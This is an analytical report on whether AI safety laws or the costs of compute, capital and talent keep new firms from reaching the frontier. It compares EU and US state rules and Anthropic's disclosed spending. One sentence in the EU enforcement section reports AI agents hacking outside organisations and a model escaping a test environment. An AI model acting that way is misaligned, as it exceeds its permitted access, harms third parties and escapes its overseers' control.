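# Separating regulatory barriers from compute, capital and talent barriers to frontier AI entry

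## What would it mean for regulation, rather than cost, to keep newcomers out?

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Few organisations do this. Critics of AI safety law argue that the law will keep the number small, while others attribute the scarcity to the cost of chips, data centres and researchers. The two explanations are hard to separate because the first broad legal duties backed by penalties took effect in Europe and the United States in 2025 and 2026, while the cost of training a leading model was climbing steeply. A shortage of newcomers would therefore look much the same under either explanation.

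### Entry and its stages

Entry means that a new organisation becomes a frontier developer, which happens in three stages: founders set up the organisation and find funding, they train a model at frontier scale, and the model matches the leaders. Elon Musk's xAI got through all three quickly. Korinek and Vipra (2024) record in *Concentrating Intelligence* that xAI's Grok-2 reached the top three of a popular leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding, and they infer that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Inflection AI also raised money, but Microsoft hired away its co-founders and most of its staff in 2024.

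Much of the disagreement about whether AI is closed to newcomers is about which stage matters. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that training costs do not bar competition at all. They accept that building the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that building one just as good six months later is cheap, because algorithms improve and because each further gain in capability takes a disproportionate increase in computing power. Customers can therefore buy something close to the best model from a firm that never paid to build the best one. This argument is about competition for customers, and a newcomer that wants to match the leaders without a six-month delay must still pay the full cost.

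### Two definitions of a barrier

Economists have never agreed on what a barrier to entry is. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion to a dispute between Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as "an advantage of established sellers in an industry over potential entrant sellers". He measured this advantage by how far established sellers could persistently keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. In 1968, Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that entrants must bear but firms already in the industry do not.

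The two definitions differ on whether high costs alone are a barrier to entry. Bain found that industries with large capital requirements and economies of scale also had high profits, and he counted both as barriers. Stigler counted neither, provided that entrants and incumbents have the same access to technology. Under his definition, the cost of a billion-dollar training run is not a barrier if OpenAI has to pay it too.

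Suppose a safety law requires all developers of large models, on identical terms, to write a safety framework, test the model and report accidents. Under Bain's definition, this is another expense of operating at scale, and it is a barrier if it helps incumbents keep prices high without attracting rivals. Under Stigler's, the answer depends on timing. Centro Competencia, a competition-law centre, notes a debate over whether the definition covers costs that established firms do not incur at present or costs that they have never incurred. A rule that binds everyone from 2026 imposes costs on old and new firms alike from then on, so it is no barrier if only present costs count. But the incumbents grew to frontier scale before the rule existed, so they never had the cost of complying while still small and unprofitable, as an entrant must.

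Whether regulation keeps newcomers out also depends on what it requires. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the more ambitious state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A compliance cost is what a developer spends or forgoes only because of a rule. That cost may be close to nothing for a laboratory that already had a safety framework, while a newcomer that would have gone without one bears it in full. Stigler could reply that the older laboratory pays for its framework too, whatever its reasons for having it.

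Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, shows that Stigler's test can give strange results. If a government limits an industry to 100 firms and sells 100 licences on the open market, every firm pays the going price and earns a normal return. By Stigler's test there is no barrier, although the state has plainly restricted entry. Carlton also objects that the usual definitions consider only where an industry settles in the long run, when the practical question is often whether rivals will arrive in two years or in ten. This objection matters more in an industry where a lead lasts about six months.

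US courts have defined barriers to entry loosely. FTC (2005), a paper submitted to the OECD, cites one federal appeals court that named regulatory requirements as an example of an entry barrier, and another that accepts either Bain's or Stigler's kind of barrier. For a question about causes, the safest definition is a wide one, in which a barrier to entry is anything that makes entry more expensive, slower or less likely to be profitable for a newcomer. Safety rules and chip prices can both qualify, so the dispute is about how much each hinders entry rather than whether to call it a barrier.

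An industry can have few firms even when nothing beyond the ordinary cost of competing keeps others out. Carlton, drawing on the economist John Sutton, compares two countries with the same fixed cost of entry. In one, each firm decides separately how much to produce (Cournot competition). In the other, firms form a cartel that anyone may join. The cartel's higher prices allow more firms to cover the fixed cost, so the competitive country has the more concentrated industry. Frontier AI may resemble the competitive country. Korinek and Vipra reported in November 2024 that many observers believed the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Few firms can survive on such prices for long, whether or not there is a safety law.

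### Fixed costs, sunk costs and small firms

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. Training is a fixed cost because the developer pays for the run once and can then answer each query at little cost. Much compliance work is fixed too, since a developer needs one safety framework and one round of tests per model whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. For example, a hypothetical duty that costs $2 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a firm earning $20 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a firm earning $20 billion.

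A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if the venture fails. A developer can resell chips that it owns, but it cannot recover the rent it paid for computing time on a failed model. McAfee and Mialon argue that the size of a cost does not deter entry by itself, since most firms can find the capital if entry looks profitable. Sunk costs deter entry by making failure more expensive. When the market is also uncertain, a firm has reason to wait and learn more, because it gives up the option of staying out once it spends the money. McAfee and Mialon call such costs "ancillary" barriers, meaning that they are weak or harmless alone but strengthen other barriers, and several together can amount to a serious one.

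An unclear rule could work this way. In July 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that under the US government's process for evaluating frontier models, nobody knew what would make a withheld model safe enough to release. If that is right, the damage to a would-be entrant depends on how much it has already spent on the model awaiting release. The same vague standard would be a nuisance to a developer with $1 million at stake and might frighten off the backers of one with $1 billion at stake. That makes it hard to divide the blame neatly between the rule and the cost.

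### The entrenchment claim and the standard reply

Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that newcomers displace or join the leading developers. The claim that safety rules cause it is partly about motives and partly about effects, and its proponents tend to conflate the two.

To explain who wants the rules and why, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" model. The name comes from laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which preachers supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. In R Street's account, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists and established AI companies are the bootleggers. Legislators lack technical knowledge and rely on the companies for it, which lets the companies shape the legal categories. A commentary R Street reposted refers to "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

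The argument about effects is that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and potential entrants, so rules raise rivals' costs and protect incumbents. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, told Congress in September 2025 that "Little Tech" struggles with confusing and costly requirements, and quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). He was particularly worried about a patchwork of state laws with conflicting definitions, which would make a firm pay many of its fixed costs several times. Econlib, an economics site, went further after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency to license large models: "The capital investment makes market entry difficult; regulatory capture makes it virtually impossible."

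The motives behind a rule are weak evidence of its effects. Incumbents can lobby for a rule that turns out not to help them, and legislators can ruin small firms with a rule that no company asked for. R Street also describes the market less gloomily than its theory would suggest, calling the market for generative AI "dynamic and contestable", with the lead passing among five or six companies and about ten more close behind. Given that description, the entrenchment claim is a forecast of what rules will do and needs to be tested as one.

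The standard reply is that the rules are designed to spare small firms. Many of them apply, or become stricter, only above a threshold of training compute or revenue. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. One merit of this measure, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that it tracks cost. They estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in computing and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high enough threshold exempts startups, small businesses and university researchers. Caputo (2025) gives the same rationale, that governments can put the burdens on the big companies that "can best bear them".

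Exempting developers below a threshold is a good answer to Thierer's worry about small firms in general, but a weaker one when the concern is entry to the frontier. A startup is exempt because it has not yet trained a model at frontier scale, and it loses the exemption on the way to doing so. Investors know this and may value the company lower long before any duty applies. Defenders of thresholds can still answer that a firm able to pay for a frontier training run can also pay for the paperwork. That claim can be checked by comparing the cost of compliance with the cost of the run.

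Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the exemption narrows over time. For chips used in machine learning, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a run that costs $70 million now will cost about $7 million in seven years, and an unchanged threshold will cover much smaller organisations.

A rule may also have no effect on entry, or make it easier, and a fair test has to allow for either result. Korinek and Vipra expect the documentation and risk-management duties in the EU's AI Act to burden smaller companies and startups, but add that its transparency duties may help newcomers by showing them what established models can and cannot do.

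### What would have happened otherwise

To say that a rule kept newcomers out is to claim that more would have entered without it, all else being the same. We can't observe that counterfactual directly. Comparing the number of entrants in the years before and after the rule can stand in for it only if nothing else that affects entry changed.

Comparing entry before and after a rule isolates the rule's effect only if nothing else that affects entry changed in between. The cost of training is a severe confounder because it also affects entry and changes over the same period. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year over a decade and a half. If entry fell after 2025, a before-and-after count would combine the effect of the rules with that of several more years of rising costs, with no way to separate them.

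Costs and rules are also unlikely to have risen together by accident. Larger training runs cost more and produce more capable models, which give legislators more to worry about. Compute thresholds strengthen this link because they apply the law to developers who train with a great deal of compute, and those developers are, almost by definition, the ones who face the high costs. Heim and Koessler recommend this feature as fair to small firms, but it makes the rule's effect harder to measure.

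Researchers usually estimate the counterfactual from a comparison group of developers or places that face the same costs but are not subject to the rule. If entry fell more where the rule applied than where it did not, the difference between the two falls is an estimate of the rule's effect. Ideally, researchers would assign the rule at random. Governments do not legislate that way, so researchers look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that exposes some developers to a rule and spares similar ones. The estimate depends heavily on how similar the two groups are. The method also fails if the rule affects the spared group anyway, as it would if laboratories in a state without a law had to follow a neighbouring state's law to sell in that neighbouring state.

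### A worked example

Even perfect evidence would leave a difficulty, which the invented numbers below illustrate. Each number is the chance that a well-run new organisation becomes a frontier developer.

| | Low costs | High costs |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Safety rules | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Of 100 such organisations, 40 succeed when neither barrier is present and 5 when both are, so the two barriers together lower the success rate by 35 percentage points. How many of those points are due to regulation?

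How much of the decline is attributed to the rules depends on whether they come before or after the rise in costs. If the rules come first, they lower the chance from 0.40 to 0.30, a loss of 10 percentage points, and higher costs then lower it by another 25 points, to 0.05. If costs rise first, they lower the chance from 0.40 to 0.10, and the rules then lower it by only 5 points, to the same 0.05.

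The ranking reverses in proportional terms, because the rules cut the chance of success by a quarter when costs are low and by half when costs are high. It can be true both that the rules halve a newcomer's chances, as an opponent might report, and that they account for 5 points out of 35, as a defender might.

Whether the barriers reinforce each other also depends on whether their effects are measured in points or proportions. Subtracting both separate effects (10 points and 30 points) from 0.40 gives a prediction of zero, so the actual 0.05 is higher than predicted. Multiplying 0.40 by three quarters and then by one quarter gives a prediction of 0.075, so the actual figure is lower than predicted. Econlib's remark that capital makes entry difficult and capture makes it nearly impossible fits these numbers when the effects are measured in proportions. Measured in points, most of the drop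 comes from capital, before the rules are added.

One way to settle on a single figure is the Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. It takes each possible order of arrival, works out what each cause contributes in that order, and averages:

Regulation: ½ × (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.075

Costs: ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.275

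The accounting rule attributes 7.5 of the 35 points, or about 21 per cent, to regulation and 27.5 to costs. It is useful because the shares add up to the whole loss and don't depend on which cause is listed first. But 7.5 points is not the effect of any change a government could make. Repealing the rules would restore 5 points if costs stayed high, or 10 if costs had never risen.

Evidence can supply only three of the table's four cells. A before-and-after comparison gives the past value of 0.40 and the present value of 0.05. A comparison group that faces high costs but no rules would give the 0.10, and with it the 5 points that the rules remove at today's costs. The remaining cell, 0.30, is entry under safety rules with cheap training. That combination never occurred, so only a model or a guess can provide the value. A legislator weighing repeal doesn't need it, but a historian asking how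 the industry came to have so few members does. The share due to regulation depends on which baseline is used.

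## Which laws bind frontier developers, since when, and whom do they exempt?

To estimate how safety rules affect entry, a researcher has to record which developers were subject to which law each month. Europe and the United States legislated later than China, and their record is short. The four relevant laws are the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. As of early December 2026, only the EU and California laws are in force. The tables below compare the four laws with an earlier US executive order, and most of the entries are based on a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

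| Rule | Proposed | Signed | Duties begin | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | n/a | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 | No penalty named in the order; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
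| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Same dates |

| Law | Covers | Fuller duties apply to | What the fuller duties are | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^23 FLOP on the EU market | Models above 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions both ways | Assess and reduce serious risks, test the model, secure it, report incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
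| California SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk assessments with each new model, report on internal use every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California, with a more detailed framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
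| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California, plus a yearly outside audit | Similar to California's; also $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |

A researcher who assumed that developers began to anticipate each law when it was proposed would date that anticipation too early, because lawmakers added some of the duties later. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, but the duty to publish a safety framework entered the bill only that July. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no duties for general-purpose models. CSIS describes how the EU "scrambled" to add them in 2023, after ChatGPT, so the error in the European case would be about two years.

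### The forerunner: Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 was the first US rule to single out AI developers by training compute. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and how it did in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

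The order is of little use for studying entry because it lasted less than 15 months, and hardly any publicly known model had passed 10^26 FLOP by the time it ended. Its main legacy is the threshold, since CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later state bills to the order.

### The EU AI Act

The lower European threshold also covers models far below the frontier. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts most open-source models from the documentation duties, but not those above the higher threshold.

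The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the extra duties in the table then apply. The provider must also notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in computing. Because the Act has no revenue test, a startup can come under the full European duties long before it comes under any duty in California. METR notes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. A newcomer near the threshold may therefore not know in advance which duties it will have.

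The EU AI Act's maximum fine is proportionally larger for small firms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives it as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so every provider with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million cap. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover risks at most €600 million, or 3% of a year's sales, while a startup with €5 million risks three years' sales. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, and the Commission is unlikely to bankrupt a startup over a late document, but an investor who looks only at the worst case will see a larger relative risk in the smaller firm.

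The transitional rule also treats old and new firms differently. Providers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. A newcomer has no such models, so everything it sells must comply from its first day. By Stigler's definition, this difference is a barrier to entry while it lasts. It is probably a small one at the frontier, because developers there replace their models so often that those from mid-2025 soon make up little of their sales.

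Most developers meet the duties for systemic-risk models by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must demonstrate compliance another way. Signatories agree to engage outside evaluators for new frontier models, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. Four weeks is a noticeable delay in an industry where a lead lasts about six months, although testing can overlap with other work on the model. A signatory may skip the outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Established developers can use this exception more easily because they have earlier models of their own to compare with.

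The AI Office could not enforce these rules for the first year. It held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it still prefers these to its formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order changes, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model taken off the market. The AI Omnibus, a recent amending law, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so headlines about a delayed AI Act can mislead anyone coding exposure to it.

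The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to send them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect to receive a second one and then be fined.

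Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the security questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. If those were the large laboratories, they avoided some formal work that firms less familiar to the regulator had to do. Outsiders cannot check this because Virkkunen did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Both companies are incumbents, so the best-known enforcement so far has raised costs for established firms.

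### Two tiers in the American state laws

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share the same two tiers. The lower tier covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers must report serious safety incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but New York's law does not. The upper tier adds fuller duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory inside a large technology company is therefore in the upper tier as soon as it begins training a model above the threshold, while an independent laboratory with the same model may not be.

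California's fines apply only to the upper tier. METR describes the penalty of up to $1 million per violation as one for "a large frontier developer", the statute's phrase for a company above the revenue line. A smaller developer still has legal duties, and an employee can sue it for retaliation, but it does not face those fines for failing to report an incident. If binding means backed by penalties, most of the lower tier's duties are barely binding.

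Large developers write their own safety frameworks and have considerable freedom over how much to promise in them. The state can fine them for breaking those promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Even in the Illinois audit, the auditor checks only whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether the model is safe.

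New York and Illinois require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. Illinois is the strictest in other respects. From 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement each year and pay a share of the state's administrative costs, and from 2028 it must hire an independent auditor annually. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit. Companies that were already large when the governor signed the law in July 2026 got almost 18 months to prepare for the audit, but a developer that first qualifies as large after the audits begin will get 90 days.

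These are three of about 150 AI laws that US states have enacted, by the same centre's count. Most of the others concern particular uses of AI, and a newcomer may have to comply with many of them once it sells products. They are part of the patchwork that worries Thierer, but they do not single out frontier developers.

### How New York changed its test

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). One amendment replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test.

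The old $100 million test added little to the compute threshold, because nearly anyone training at frontier scale would have met it. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a single run of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million. Revenue instead measures whether a company has found customers.

The difference is greatest for a laboratory with a lot of capital and nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company spent $1 billion on computing for a frontier model, the June text would have imposed the full duties as soon as its spending passed $100 million. The law as signed would impose only the light duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, however much it spent.

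This weakens the objection that a startup loses its exemption on the way to the frontier. Under a revenue test, it keeps most of the exemption while it raises money and trains its model, and may keep it even after the model matches the leaders. The fuller American duties apply when it can most easily pay for them. Investors who plan for success will still take those duties into account, but they can expect the company to have half a billion dollars in annual sales by then. A newcomer that wants European customers, however, must meet Europe's full duties at 10^25 FLOP, whether or not it has revenue.

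The same feature worries people who care about the law's safety purpose, since a developer's lack of sales doesn't make its model less dangerous. For entry, though, it means the American rules put their heaviest duties on companies that have already entered.

### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress has not passed a law that replaces the state rules. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. There is a voluntary framework, dated June 2026, for giving the government access to models before release, but the government has also issued orders against particular models.

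A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would still have duties. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would require frameworks, safety reports and outside audits from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold that the states use. The Republican congressman Chip Roy called pre-empting state laws a "non-starter". The dispute was unresolved at the end of November 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described how one privacy group had contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the previous December.

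The states have prepared for a federal law. All three let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. This gives developers some protection against having to do the same compliance work twice. But the threat of pre-emption complicates any study of the New York and Illinois laws, because a company that expects Congress to override a law may not prepare for it.

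### Few months and few firms

By early December 2026, the European duties had applied for sixteen months, but the AI Office had been able to enforce them for only four. California's law, SB 53, had been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. No company founded since any of these laws took effect has yet had the 17 months that xAI needed to reach the top three of a leaderboard. Even at xAI's pace, a company founded the day SB 53 came into force would not reach that point until June 2027. One would therefore expect no such company among the leaders today, with or without the laws.

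California's upper tier also contains few developers. There is no official count, but the total is probably around ten or lower, since a company must pass both the compute and the revenue thresholds. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to frontier laws, "and others". All the companies it names reached the frontier before the law took effect, so their experience can show how much compliance costs an incumbent but not how many newcomers the law deterred, because those organisations would never have got far enough to appear in anybody's data.

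### What developers already did

Leading developers were already doing much of what these laws require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments on frontier safety. CSIS compared these commitments with the state bills, the EU's Code and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication at least in part, an assessment of risks, and steps to reduce those risks. The overlap is partly the companies' own doing, since Anthropic offered its proposal as a model for legislators.

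Legislators also removed some duties that would have gone beyond existing practice. An early version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation of models, but the requirement drew fierce opposition and was removed. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois then adopted its procedural audit, which is probably the clearest new cost in the American laws, although it does not start until 2028.

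Other duties are new mainly because they make disclosure regular. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in July that developers were inconsistent about when, or whether, they published model cards, which describe a new model and its tests. It also found that no major developer published risk assessments for models used only inside the company, as the draft of SB 53 would have required. The final law instead requires large developers to send summaries of those assessments to the state every three months. Deadlines for reporting incidents and fines for developers that break their own frameworks also go beyond the voluntary commitments.

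Subtracting developers' 2024 practices from the 2026 requirements can misstate the cost of the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation contends that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. If so, voluntary practice might have declined further without legislation, and the law costs incumbents more than the subtraction suggests. Some companies may also have adopted frameworks because they expected regulation, in which case they bore part of its cost before any law existed. A newcomer has no earlier practice to subtract, though its investors and business customers might have insisted on a safety framework even without the law.

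## How fast did the compute, capital and talent barriers rise over the same years?

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, before the European duties or California's SB 53 applied, and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, when both applied. Computing is only one of the non-legal barriers. A newcomer also needs money to pay for it and researchers who know how to use it, and each of the three can run short for its own reasons.

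### Compute

The narrowest measure of the compute barrier is the cost of one training run. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that at this pace one would cost over $1 billion by 2027. Laboratories also pay for experiments, failed runs and answering customers' queries. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI, reports that total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

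These totals overstate the cost of entry because they include the cost of serving customers, which a newcomer doesn't yet have. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. The training spending alone would pay for nearly sixty runs of 10^26 FLOP, the American legal threshold, at Heim and Koessler's figure of about $70 million each. A developer can therefore cross that threshold for a small fraction of what it costs to keep up with the leaders.

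The leaders now plan in units of one gigawatt, the power that a very large data centre's servers can draw. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs about $44 billion to build, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, electrical equipment, labour and land. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, put the cost at up to $50 billion, according to The Information, a technology news site.

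Few newcomers would build a site themselves, but over time the rent they pay has to cover the owner's costs. Epoch AI estimates these costs at about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the chips stayed useful for three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion a year in this model.

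A company with that much money may still fail to get the capacity. When buyers want more than sellers will supply at the going price, sellers ration it by choosing who gets it. Franzen reports that Anthropic told investors it had sought more computing than cloud providers were willing to supply. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop their own AI products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

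Scarcity also raises the price of the remaining capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, about half its compute bill. It told investors that this cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year deals, and named it as a main reason for an operating loss that quarter (quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A newcomer would pay the short-term price for all its computing unless a supplier agreed to reserve capacity for a customer with no revenue.

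The supply of AI chips is growing fast, though more slowly than the leaders' spending. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, world spending on those chips has grown about 1.8 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). Anthropic and OpenAI are probably taking a rising share.

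Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power does not go to frontier developers, so despite the shortage, a newcomer that bids high enough could draw some away from other uses. Anthropic found a new supplier in SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI. SpaceX absorbed xAI, the most successful recent entrant, in 2026, three years after xAI was founded. Forlini reports that between May and October Anthropic signed deals to rent up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing. Chinese developers are less able to bid for computing power because US export controls limit which chips they can buy.

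### Capital

Anthropic disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its initial public offering. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*), so it has not had to publish comparable accounts.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion, of which 53% went to computing and infrastructure. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.17 billion and personnel $3.15 billion, or a little under 19% each. Revenue of $16.3 billion covered nearly all of these expenses, which is one reason not to treat the $17 billion as the cost of entry. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. By that count, Anthropic reached the frontier using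 about $10 billion of investors' money, and its customers paid for the rest. But Anthropic started in 2021, when training runs were far cheaper, so reaching the frontier would probably cost more now.

Anthropic's future obligations are far larger than its past spending. By 10 November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table shows some of the largest. Its entries for the three cloud contracts come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

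| Commitment | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | As Google |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | As Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs through 2029 |
| Equipment lease | About $125.2 billion | Five years' rent, excluding interest |
| All commitments | $900.9 billion | $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September 2026; $451.6 billion before the end of 2030; nearly all the rest by 2045 |

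Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the first year, more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so it has to keep growing to pay that from sales. OpenAI's commitments were about $750 billion in September, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

Contracts that a developer must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity are close to a sunk cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to reserve computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it reserves too little, customers go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. A new entrant has to make the same kind of commitment without past sales on which to base a forecast.

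Lenders have so far been willing to finance the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.

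Broadcom, which benefits when customers install more of these chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest covered portion, $24 billion, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that isn't covered. They also get repaid last on the uncovered portion, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates. At most, the promise saves 2.75 percentage points on the $24 billion, or $660 million a year.

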